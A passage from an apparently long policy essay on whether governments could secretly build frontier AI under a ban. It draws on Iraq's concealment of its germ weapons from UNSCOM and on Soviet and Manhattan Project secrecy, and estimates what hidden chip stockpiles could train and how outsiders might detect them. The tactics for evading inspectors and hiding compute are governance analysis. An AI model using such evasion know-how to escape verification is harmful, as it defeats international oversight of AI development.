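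A similar effect is likely with AI. If a government decided to build superintelligence after signing a ban, it would tell fewer people than if the work were legal. The people it left out would include many of those best able to say that the project was unsafe or pointless. This could happen even if the ban did not make the government any more likely to start the project.

In 1971 the Soviet government also had four decades of laboratories, a general whose career depended on them, and a habit of hiding the work. No government is publicly known to have the equivalent for frontier AI. If a taboo formed before any state had trained its own frontier models, governments would only have to refrain from starting a program, which is easier than closing one that already has a staff, a budget and defenders. The longer a defense ministry has been building its own models when a taboo forms, the more its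 position will resemble that of the Soviet General Staff in 1972.

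## Iraq's hidden biological weapons program and the inspectors who found it

Iraq is the only country where international inspectors have monitored biological sites to keep a government from making weapons. It hid a large biological weapons program from those inspectors for four years. Some people cite Iraq as proof that governments cheat on bans, and others cite it as proof that inspectors catch the cheating. Both readings depend on what Iraq had promised when it built the weapons, which was less than the Soviet Union had promised.

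### What bound Iraq, and when

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention on May 11, 1972, but did not ratify it until June 19, 1991. Both dates appear in the Arms Control Association's *Signatories to the Biological Weapons Convention* and AMPEID's *Iraq*. A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is not yet a party, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Building the banned weapons looks like such an act, though this duty is vaguer than the ban itself. Iraq had also joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, while keeping the right to ignore it against states that had not joined or that broke it first. Iraq never used its biological weapons in war, so it did not breach the protocol's ban on using them.

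Iraq did almost all the work in the 19 years between signing the Biological Weapons Convention and ratifying it. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraqi officials later said that the government had decided to acquire biological weapons in 1974, that a first institute had achieved little and closed in 1978, and that a second effort began in 1985. Production began in 1988 and ended in January 1991, when a US-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait.

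The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on April 3, set the terms of the ceasefire. It invited Iraq to ratify the Biological Weapons Convention and ordered it to give up its biological weapons whether or not it ratified. Iraq had 15 days to declare everything it had. International inspectors would supervise the destruction and then monitor the country to make sure the work did not resume. The embargo on Iraq's exports, including oil, would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. The new UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, took charge of the biological, chemical and missile inspections.

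Iraq therefore built its weapons before the convention fully bound it, and broke a binding order by concealing them. It ratified the convention while its officials were denying the program and cleaning the sites. From then on, the convention also forbade Iraq to keep such weapons. Iraq may still have had some, because it was secretly destroying its stocks at about that time. Iraq is thus a much weaker example than the Soviet Union of a government breaking the convention, but a very good example of a government deceiving inspectors.

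### What Saddam Hussein expected from the weapons

In November 1990, three months after his army invaded Kuwait, Saddam Hussein boasted to his advisers that "only few in the world come to our level" in chemical and germ weapons. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* quotes the remark in introducing a paper by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, an inspector who helped launch and manage UNSCOM's biological monitoring. Saddam was badly wrong about the germ weapons, since the Soviet program, which was also secret, was many times larger.

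After the 2003 invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to find out what weapons Iraq had. Its *Biological Warfare* (2004), part of the Duelfer report, gives the fullest account of Saddam's intentions. The group judged that in 1991 he wanted "war-winning weapons" that would extend Iraq's power over much of the Middle East and beyond. Iraqi leaders believed that gas had stopped Iran's ground offensives in the 1980s. Mahmud Bilal, a scientist in the program, told the group that the war with Iran had revived the biological work and that Iraq also wanted a counterweight to Israel. Iraq had already broken the taboo on gas and thought it had gained from it, which probably made the taboo on germs easier to ignore.

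Early in January 1991, Saddam chose Israeli cities as the first targets, followed by Riyadh and Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, and American forces if they used unconventional weapons. He called it "a life and death issue" and had the orders sealed in writing in case something happened to him. The biological weapons were crude because the program had rushed to fill them after the invasion of Kuwait. Their aim was terror, and the commander of Iraq's missile forces admitted that a biological warhead would have served its purpose if enough of its contents survived for the enemy to detect them. The Survey Group concluded that Iraq would have fired the weapons only if an enemy threatened the regime in and around Baghdad.

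Iraqi officials sometimes told UNSCOM that the weapons were meant to counter a larger army, and sometimes that they were a last resort if someone attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM was not convinced that the weapons were only for retaliation, partly because documents showed that Iraq had deployed its chemical weapons in a way that suited a surprise attack.

Saddam expected less from his biological weapons than the decisive advantage that people now attribute to superintelligence. Still, for a leader who feels that his survival is at stake, the prospect of a last-resort weapon outweighs a great deal of disgrace. A secret weapon was also a poor deterrent, a drawback the Soviet leaders had accepted too.

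### Four years of concealment

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons programs. He decided not to declare the biological one, and Saddam approved. On April 18, 1991, Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's senior ministers, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that Iraq had no such program. Scientists had to sign a paper that threatened them with execution if they told inspectors about the production of biological agents. According to a former official, Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most, so he probably thought he could wait them out.

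Al Hakam, a plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad, was the center of the program. The coalition did not know about it and so did not bomb it during the war, though it did destroy an infant formula factory that it had mistaken for a key biological site. Before a UNSCOM team arrived in September 1991, Hussein Kamel pressed the staff to turn Al Hakam into a commercial plant that would supposedly make a pesticide and a protein for animal feed.

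Bilal later described the whole effort as a "100% cover story", and not a very convincing one. An economic study found that the plant could make only kilograms of the protein, while Iraq needed 70 tonnes a year, so from 1993 Iraq enlarged Al Hakam to make the story more believable. The expansion also gave Iraq a larger plant to convert back if the inspectors left, and kept the scientists together and in practice.

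UNSCOM's inspectors could arrive at any site without notice, interview staff, copy documents, take samples and install cameras. Iraq had agreed to these terms in May 1991 only under an implicit threat of renewed war. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996), Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, called them the most intrusive inspection rules yet put into practice. He thought that the right to go anywhere was useful only to inspectors who knew where to go. UNSCOM sent Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments for comment. A few shared satellite photographs or reports from defectors, and the United States lent a U-2 spy plane.

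Iraqi officials responded with what Tucker calls "cheat and retreat". When inspectors proved a declaration false, the officials admitted what the inspectors already knew and claimed the new version was complete. In time, the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence reports, because Iraq disclosed little that the inspectors had not already learned from those reports.

### How the story came apart

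UNSCOM's staff found the biological program largely by checking Iraq's statements for consistency. Iraq declared that only 10 scientists had worked on biological warfare, all on defense. The inspectors knew of top officials and technical staff but hardly any middle managers, so they suspected that Iraq was hiding senior scientists. They eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. The figure of 10 may have been partly true, since Iraq later said it had that many staff at the end of 1985.

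The purchasing records were even more damaging. Before 1991, Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow microbes. Inspectors found 22 tonnes unused at several sites, and Iraq claimed that hospitals had used the other 20 tonnes for diagnosis. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a digest of UNSCOM's reports, explains why this claim was implausible. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 20 tonnes would have lasted at least a century, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. It also came in large drums, while hospitals buy small packets. Iraq said the order was a one-time mistake.

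Some of the equipment at Al Hakam also did not suit the products Iraq said it made there, and only inspectors who understood the equipment would have noticed. Tucker argues that the evidence at a plant with both civilian and military uses usually lies in small details like these, so he considered inspectors who had served on several missions especially valuable.

UNSCOM reviewed all its biological evidence in the autumn of 1994, and inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. In February 1995 it told Iraq it had concluded that there had been a full offensive program, with Al Hakam at its center. The serious effort to expose the program therefore took less than a year, though it relied on material UNSCOM had collected since 1991. Iraq was able to hide the program for four years partly because UNSCOM had focused much of its attention on chemical weapons and missiles in the earlier years.

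Iraq's official account changed as follows.

| Date | What Iraq said | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | It had no biological weapons program | The Security Council had demanded a full declaration |
| May 1992 | A few people had done defensive research | Inspectors had visited Al Hakam |
| March 1995 | The same: 10 people, working from 1985 to 1990 | UNSCOM had presented its conclusions |
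| July 1, 1995 | It had an offensive program and had produced agents, but had never put them into weapons | UNSCOM had refused even to start checking the March version |
| August 17, 1995 | It had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads | Hussein Kamel had fled to Jordan |

Iraq made its first admission about the program in July, more than five weeks before the defection of Hussein Kamel, which people sometimes credit with exposing it. Kamel drove out of Baghdad on August 7 and reached Amman the next day. The United Nations' *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the July admission to UNSCOM's investigations and "irrefutable evidence". That is UNSCOM's view of its own work, and it leaves out the embargo. In May, Aziz had offered to discuss the biological program if Iraq's chances of getting sanctions lifted looked good, and by the end of June he had decided that UNSCOM's latest report was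 encouraging enough. Iraq gave up its denials because the evidence had discredited them and because it hoped to sell oil again.

Iraq revealed the rest of the secret because Hussein Kamel defected. On August 4 it had submitted a declaration that still denied filling any weapons, and it was threatening to end all cooperation if the Council made no progress on sanctions by August 31. After he fled, Iraq dropped the threat, blamed him for hiding the information, and invited UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, back to Baghdad. Iraqi officials admitted to the bombs and warheads on the evening Ekéus arrived. He met Hussein Kamel only afterwards, on his way home through Jordan, so Iraq presumably confessed because it expected Hussein Kamel to reveal everything.

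At the end of that visit, Ekéus complained publicly that he had not received a single document. An Iraqi general suggested that on the way to the airfield he stop at a farm that had belonged to Hussein Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekéus's team found boxes holding well over half a million pages. Iraq had always claimed to have destroyed its records in 1991. Most of the papers concerned nuclear weapons, and the Survey Group counted only about 200 items on the biological program. Even so, the group dates most of what it knows about that program to the disclosures between August 1995 and early 1996. In June 1996, UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam with explosives.

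### What monitoring prevented, and what it missed

UNSCOM's biological monitoring began in full in April 1995, three months before Iraq's first admission. It covered 79 sites, including universities, vaccine plants, breweries and dairies, because a government could convert equipment at any of them to weapons production. Inspectors put cameras at the most important sites and tagged equipment so Iraq could not quietly move it, and a Baghdad-based team made surprise visits. By 1998, according to the FAS digest, 11 inspectors were tracking 1,335 pieces of equipment.

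Kraatz-Wadsack concludes that this system deterred Iraq from restarting the program, because nobody has found evidence that Iraq did banned biological work while the system was operating. She helped run it, so she is not a neutral judge. However, the Survey Group, which had no stake in UNSCOM's reputation, also found no sign that Iraq did biological work for military purposes after 1996. It thought monitoring had made secret use of civilian plants difficult and risky.

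The Survey Group gave at least as much weight to poverty. By late 1995 sanctions had ruined Iraq's economy, and Saddam wanted them lifted more than he wanted a biological program that offered him no real capability. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, and no inspectors returned until November 2002. The Survey Group believed that Iraq could have revived a basic program within weeks or months of deciding to, yet it found no indication that Iraq had tried. If only monitoring had been stopping Saddam, he would probably have started again in those four years. Sanctions and the loss of Al Hakam still limited him, though, and he may have lost interest. Monitoring probably helped, but the Iraqi case does not show how well it would work against a rich government that still wanted the weapons.

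The inspectors had the right to go anywhere and eventually exposed a large factory, but they missed some smaller operations. Iraq's intelligence service ran as many as five undeclared laboratories around Baghdad, and neither UNSCOM nor the commission that replaced it knew they existed. Until the mid-1990s, the service developed poisons for assassinations and tested some on prisoners, who died. The Survey Group found no evidence tying these laboratories to military weapons, but it could not establish everything the service had done in them.

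The inspectors also could not confirm that the weapons were gone. Iraq destroyed its stocks secretly in 1991 and possibly 1992, although the Council had ordered it to destroy them under international supervision. When Iraq finally told the inspectors, it had little reliable evidence of the destruction. In July 1998 a panel of international experts concluded that they could not verify Iraq's declaration. After 2003 the Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 bombs and all 25 warheads, which left up to 25 bombs unaccounted for.

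By then the United States and Britain had invaded, partly because they believed Iraq still had biological weapons and was making more in mobile factories. The Survey Group examined two suspicious trailers and concluded they were almost certainly for producing hydrogen. Saddam had given up the weapons but received little credit for it, because he had spent years lying to the inspectors who could have confirmed it.

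### What carries over to AI

Iraq's intelligence service was involved in the biological weapons program from the start and, in the 1970s, hid the work inside a research institute disguised as an ordinary academic body. Iraq had no open biological weapons industry, so its program is not an example of a taboo driving open work into secrecy.

The case also does not show a taboo failing on its own. While Iraq was hiding its program, stigma was probably the weakest of the pressures on it. It had lost a war, it could not freely sell its oil, and foreign inspectors were walking through its factories. Even so, it took four years to make a partial confession, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a taboo on AI without inspectors. The taboo had also not stopped Iraq from building the weapons in earlier years, though some foreign suppliers were cautious. A Swiss company could not get an export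 license for equipment that Iraq ordered in 1988, so Iraq took equipment from a veterinary vaccine plant. A government cut off from new AI chips could similarly take chips from a commercial data center.

Deceiving inspectors for four years, as Iraq did, would matter more for AI because a government could go through several generations of models in that time. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to Astra in three and a half years. But the Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq was still researching agents for use as weapons after 1991. Iraq hid a program that had ended, along with the plant and people it would need to start another. A factory that has stopped making weapons is easier to hide than one that still makes them, and a secret AI program would have to keep training new models.

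UNSCOM's best method was to compare what suppliers had sold Iraq with what inspectors could find, and ask Iraq to explain the difference. The same method would work well for AI chips, whose sales PauseAI wants governments to track, as long as honest sales records existed outside the country being inspected.

UNSCOM's powers would be much harder to reproduce. Tucker points out that the winners of a war imposed them, and that no negotiated treaty could be as intrusive. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. The United States and China, the countries most able to run a secret frontier program, would face inspectors only if they agreed to. MIRI's proposed treaty relies on leaders being frightened enough to agree, and we can learn little about such leaders from Iraq, because Saddam never thought the weapons endangered his own government.

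A government cheating on an AI ban with inspections may be most likely to do what Iraq did between 1991 and 1995. It would stop the forbidden work, keep the researchers together on something permitted, and wait for the inspectors to leave. Keeping the team together would be easier to justify with AI than it was at Al Hakam, because a national laboratory that really did run existing models for hospitals or tax offices would have a legitimate reason to keep its chips and staff.

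## Whether a hidden program could keep up

A government that stopped its AI work and waited for the inspectors to leave, as Iraq did with its germ weapons, would resume with old models. That would be only a small disadvantage if everyone else had stopped too. A program that kept working in secret would need its own sources of money, chips and talent, which AI companies now get from investors, customers and an open market. How much it needed would depend on how fast the rest of the world was advancing.

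### What frontier work uses now

AI models run on specialized chips, which analysts count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory about a million, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, 615,000. These are middle estimates, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

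The five laboratories together had AI chips equivalent to about 6.1 million H100s. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so most AI computing capacity belongs to other users.

Power use and spending have grown along with the chips. OpenAI's computing capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Matching one leading company would take a sum comparable to the Pentagon's entire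 budget for classified research, which is tens of billions of dollars a year.

Customers help pay for frontier development. OpenAI has around a billion users, and serving them took about half of its computing in 2025, while research and training took the rest. A hidden program would have no customers, so it would depend on its government's budget. But it could use all its chips for research and training, so it could match OpenAI's research effort with about half as many.

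Few people know how to do frontier AI development. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and notes a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them could probably learn the rest of what they need, given time and colleagues who already know it.

### What hidden chips could train

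Under the treaty that MIRI's team proposes, inspectors would track chips from the factory onward. One member of the team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents might still escape monitoring, but says that nobody really knows. A government could hide chips before the treaty took effect, or buy gaming chips in bulk and modify them.

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. If a run uses 35 percent of that capacity, each chip performs 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 over 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

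The power estimate uses Epoch AI's method for Grok 4. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, the equipment around it roughly doubles that, and cooling adds a fifth to the total, which makes 1.7 kilowatts per chip at peak and about 1.3 on average. Epoch AI estimates that a data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing power equal to 700,000 H100s, cost $35 billion to build, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

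| Hidden H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Comparison | Power | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | Somewhat more than GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | About 15 megawatts | $0.5 billion |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | About two-thirds of Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) | About 150 megawatts | $5 billion |
| 500,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | Three times Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26) | About 750 megawatts | $25 billion |

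The figures for GPT-4 and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI, which rates its GPT-4 estimate as low-precision. Grok 4 is the largest training run in Epoch's public records, but Anthropic and OpenAI no longer publish such numbers. One outside estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27, close to what 500,000 hidden chips could do in 100 days.

The low end of the guess is more worrying than GPT-4's release date of March 2023 suggests, because developers have since learned to get far more out of the same computing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was a much better model than GPT-4, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that it took only about 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Even 10,000 hidden chips would need only a little over three days to pass the training limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

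A hoard of 100,000 chips would have been the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024, judging by Epoch AI's records. Hiding that many chips is also plausible. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000, so $3 billion would buy at most 96,000 of them, and probably fewer because the shipments were whole servers.

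The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The 35 percent rate may be too low, since Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 (246 million H100-hours and about 5 × 10^26 operations) imply about 56 percent. At that rate, 100,000 chips would match Grok 4 in about 100 days. A patient government could also train for a year. Newer chips use less power for the same work. OpenAI's fleet averages about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that level the largest program in the table would need only about 550 megawatts.

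The final training run is only part of the computing a laboratory needs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025. Most of the 2024 research computing went to experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says companies experiment before they commit to a long run because they want to be sure the method is right. The article also notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A program that used all its chips for one giant run could waste most of its computing.

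A hidden program with 100,000 chips that gave a third of its computing to final runs would need about 16 months to match Grok 4 at the 35 percent rate. That is slow compared with the companies, but a government that expected the ban to last a decade could accept it.

All of this assumes a treaty with inspectors. Under a taboo, the government could still buy chips openly and would mainly have to hide what they were for. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so half a million would be about three weeks of its shipments. If the taboo ended OpenAI's research but left its products on sale, the half of its chips used for research would become available. At the end of 2025, that was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the MIRI guess.

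China would find it harder than the United States to keep a hidden program competitive. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A Chinese program could combine several such sites or rely on smuggled chips, but a taboo alone would free far more computing for an American program than for a Chinese one.

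### A frontier that stands still

The amount of computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued in the open, a hidden program with a fixed stock of chips would soon fall far behind. One forecast is that training a leading model in 2028 will take 2 × 10^28 operations. Even 500,000 hidden chips would need more than three and a half years to perform that many, and by then companies would have moved on to larger models.

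A successful taboo would remove this difficulty by stopping the companies. The forum commenter who gave the military about three years to take the lead assumed that the companies would stop. Suppose a program starts seven months behind and advances at a third of the open industry's pre-taboo speed. If the industry keeps going, the program is 15 months behind after a year and 23 months behind after two. If the industry stops, the program catches up in 21 months. At a tenth of the industry's old speed, it would catch up in just under six years.

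Opponents of a taboo are therefore right to worry that it would push frontier development into secret state programs, despite evidence that state laboratories are slower than companies.

The program might not have to start from nothing either. A taboo on building better models would leave the existing ones in use, including those already on the Pentagon's classified networks. A government that obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could continue training it. Some weights are free to download, and Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months on its cybersecurity index. The gap may be different in other areas, but even a government without an AI company's help could start fairly near the frontier.

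A hidden program that started near the frontier would not necessarily keep advancing as fast as the industry has. Much of the industry's speed came from things that a successful taboo would remove, such as published papers and rivals whose products showed what was possible. Chip designers would also have less reason to produce better chips if their largest customers stopped buying. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and commercial demand pays for that growth. A hidden program might start with plenty of chips from 2026 but wait a long time for better ones while the old ones wore out.

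A hidden program would also have to advance well beyond the last public model, perhaps to superintelligence, to gain an advantage that justified the cost and risk. Nobody knows how many more years that would take at the program's pace.

The frontier would also start moving again if two governments developed AI in secret, because each would be trying to keep up with a rival it could not see. American officials might know they had passed the last public model but not whether they were ahead of China. They would probably assume they were not, which would give them a reason to spend more and take fewer precautions.

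### Researchers, and AI that does research

The MIRI author estimates that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, its methods would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate, but admits this is a gut estimate. If it is roughly right, a taboo that kept most of them out of secret work would matter a great deal, and a ministry that recruited even 100 of them would have a real advantage over one that recruited none.

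Stigma could plausibly have that effect on a group this small. These researchers know each other and have other well-paid options, so Miller's argument about disgrace fits them better than it fits a large workforce. But a government could also more easily take over a small group as a unit, as happened with the Stanford and MIT laboratories, and it might get a hundred critical people who had already stayed despite the disgrace.

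Limiting chips would do little to stop such a group from inventing new methods. Early research cited by the MIRI author found that developers had tested about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Some of those innovations would fail at larger scale, and finding out which ones takes many more chips.

AI systems may now be starting to replace some of these people. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision), valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. This growth is only weak evidence of how much faster the research goes. The 14-day wait that Amodei promised for Anthropic's new models suggests that he takes the possibility of replacement seriously.

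In November, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI mostly researches AI trends, so the result does not transfer directly to building models, but it suggests that a hidden program in December 2026 could not yet replace its few hundred people with AI.

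That could change within a few years, and if it did, stigma would do much less to hinder a secret program. A ministry with ten good researchers and a model able to do the work of the other 490 would not need to persuade anyone else to join. However, the model would need chips, and any chip running an agent could not be used for training, which would seriously limit a program with 10,000 chips. This limit is easing, because the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

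A taboo would therefore restrain governments more if it took hold before AI could do most of this research. The MIRI author similarly argues that inspectors would find it much harder to verify a halt under a treaty once AI systems were doing the research.

### The Manhattan Project and the covert germ programs

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence that a secret program can reach a frontier first. The army took charge of the American bomb effort in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. At its peak the project employed around 130,000 people, most of them building or running the plants that made uranium and plutonium. It cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, which is less than OpenAI plans to spend on computing this year.

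Good management seems to have limited the harm that secrecy did to the Manhattan Project. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of weapons programs, Alexander Montgomery credits Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, with keeping bureaucracy to a minimum and connecting the project's separate parts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, kept Washington informed and supportive. The project needed that support because, even as a wartime priority, it had to compete for money and materials. Groves wanted each scientist to know only what the job required, but Oppenheimer got him to accept weekly meetings at Los Alamos where the scientists discussed the whole problem.

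The project also had no open industry to keep up with. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and no company sold nuclear weapons. Recruits who learned the project's purpose mostly felt they were racing Nazi Germany, so the work carried prestige among the people who knew about it.

Biological weapons programs did worse. In her 2012 article "Barriers to Bioweapons", the biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that materials and information are not enough to make a germ weapon. Success also depends on how a program organizes its people, because much of the skill is hard to write down and passes between people who work together. A covert program restricts those contacts. Her 2014 book of the same title concludes from the Soviet case that hiding a program "dramatically raises the financial cost" and damages the science.

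The Soviet evidence fits this account. After 1972 the program had far more money and staff, and it produced anthrax by the hundreds of tons. But Ouagrham-Gormley finds that in 20 years it never produced a genetically engineered weapon, which was the purpose of the expansion. Its facilities were far apart, some scientists faked results, and good ideas at one institute seldom reached the others. Iraq replaced capable scientists with party loyalists.

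The other scholars in the roundtable admired the book but doubted parts of its argument. The political scientist Jacques Hymans asked how the Soviet program achieved anything if it was so badly organized. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped scientists avoid Moscow's interference. He also pointed to the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown toward the city. A program can be extremely dangerous even if it doesn't satisfy its generals. Montgomery thought the Soviet program had so many other problems that it was a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons.

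Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the Sverdlovsk anthrax was still under development and not yet a weapon. She added that by the 1960s the Soviet program had achieved only about as much as the American one, despite a 20-year head start. She attributed the results to secrecy combined with other causes, including political interference, poor coordination and a failing economy.

The effect of secrecy alone is hard to separate from other problems. The American germ program was legal until Nixon closed it, yet it too disappointed the military, because it had low priority, was repeatedly reorganized and had nobody like Groves to defend it. The director of South Africa's covert program had almost complete freedom and used it to enrich himself. Secrecy probably slowed all the covert programs, but these cases cannot show whether it cut their speed by a tenth or by more than half.

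Secrecy should hold back an AI program less than a germ warfare program. Microbes die or change when a laboratory moves or scales up production, while code and trained models copy exactly. Scientists would also find it harder to fake a result, since a supervisor can rerun the test. But frontier laboratories depend on unwritten experience of what goes wrong in a large training run, and a secret program would have trouble hiring people who had it.

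The Soviet program, which was good at producing what it already understood but bad at invention, may be the most useful precedent. Recent AI progress has come partly from using more computing on known methods and partly from finding better ones. A hidden program with enough chips would probably scale up known methods reasonably well. It would be weaker at finding new ones, so its progress would depend on how much of the remaining progress toward superintelligence requires new ideas, which experts disagree about.

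Whether a hidden program could keep up would also depend heavily on what the government told its recruits. An American program presented as a race against China might attract talented scientists and let them talk freely with one another on site, as at Los Alamos. A program that violated a ban its own government had signed would be more like the Soviet biological weapons program, and its managers would choose staff partly for their willingness to keep quiet.

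## Whether a secret program would be found, and how soon

A taboo gives nobody the right to inspect a rival's facilities. If a taboo were the only restraint on frontier AI, a government that suspected a rival of training models in secret would have to investigate from outside. It could use satellites, intercepted communications, and other tools of its own, which diplomats call national technical means. It could also study sales records, recruit spies, and listen to defectors or to employees who decide to talk.

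Outside surveillance works best when the forbidden activity looks different from anything permitted. Under an AI taboo, companies would probably keep running their existing models, so large AI data centers would remain legal and common, and the hard part would be learning what their chips were doing.

### What outsiders can see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the published methods for finding undeclared AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find large data centers but miss small ones among ordinary buildings. The satellite evidence comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government would have difficulty hiding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they could not rule it out.

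Electricity records help find a secret program because AI chips draw a lot of power day and night. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, so analysts can mainly use the records to decide where to look. The records usually belong to a local utility, which has little reason to show them to a foreign government.

Chip sales are easier to trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others to smaller companies or unidentified buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further digging to leave about a million chips unexplained, which roughly limits the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is high, about twice the most that the member of MIRI's team guessed might escape monitoring. Data centers also need many specialized parts besides chips, and *Verifying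 International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using the suppliers' records as well.

All of these methods find hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that one state can learn the broad shape of another's AI effort from outside, such as how much it invests in chips and power, but cannot reliably learn what the chips compute. If the Pentagon rented more of the secure cloud computing it already uses, Chinese analysts might know the building, the owner and the number of chips, but not whether the chips were sorting supply requests or training a new model.

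The research behind a new model is even harder to see. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only the chips and data centers leave much of a physical trace. A program becomes easier to notice as it gets closer to a finished model, because full-scale tests need far more chips than early experiments.

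### What Flyorov noticed

In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov (or Flerov), noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, so he knew how active the field had been. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

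Flyorov's letter may not have mattered much. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Reviewing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books in 1995, the physicist Rudolf Peierls notes that Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British committee's secret report that an atomic bomb was feasible, along with information about a German project. Flyorov's reasoning was sound, but it was stolen documents that made Stalin think seriously about a bomb.

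Physicists had taken a while to stop publishing on fission. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, physicists tried to halt publication by voluntary agreement in the spring of 1939. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and papers kept appearing for about another year. American scientists then set up a committee to control what the journals printed. Flyorov therefore drew his conclusion about two years after the gap in publication began.

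He could draw that inference only because physicists had been publishing freely and then stopped. If a taboo persuaded journals to refuse all frontier AI papers, scientists everywhere would stop publishing at once, and one country's silence would not be evidence of a secret program. Commercial secrecy has already weakened this signal.

An intelligence service might learn more from the movements of individuals. If only a few hundred people are critical to frontier work, it can notice when several of them leave their jobs and nobody knows where they went. Scher suggests interviewing such researchers and reading the open scientific literature for clues, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in its nuclear work. But a taboo would make this evidence more ambiguous, because many AI researchers would change careers and the service would have to work out which of them had joined a secret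 program.

### Seventeen years, four years, and the pace of AI

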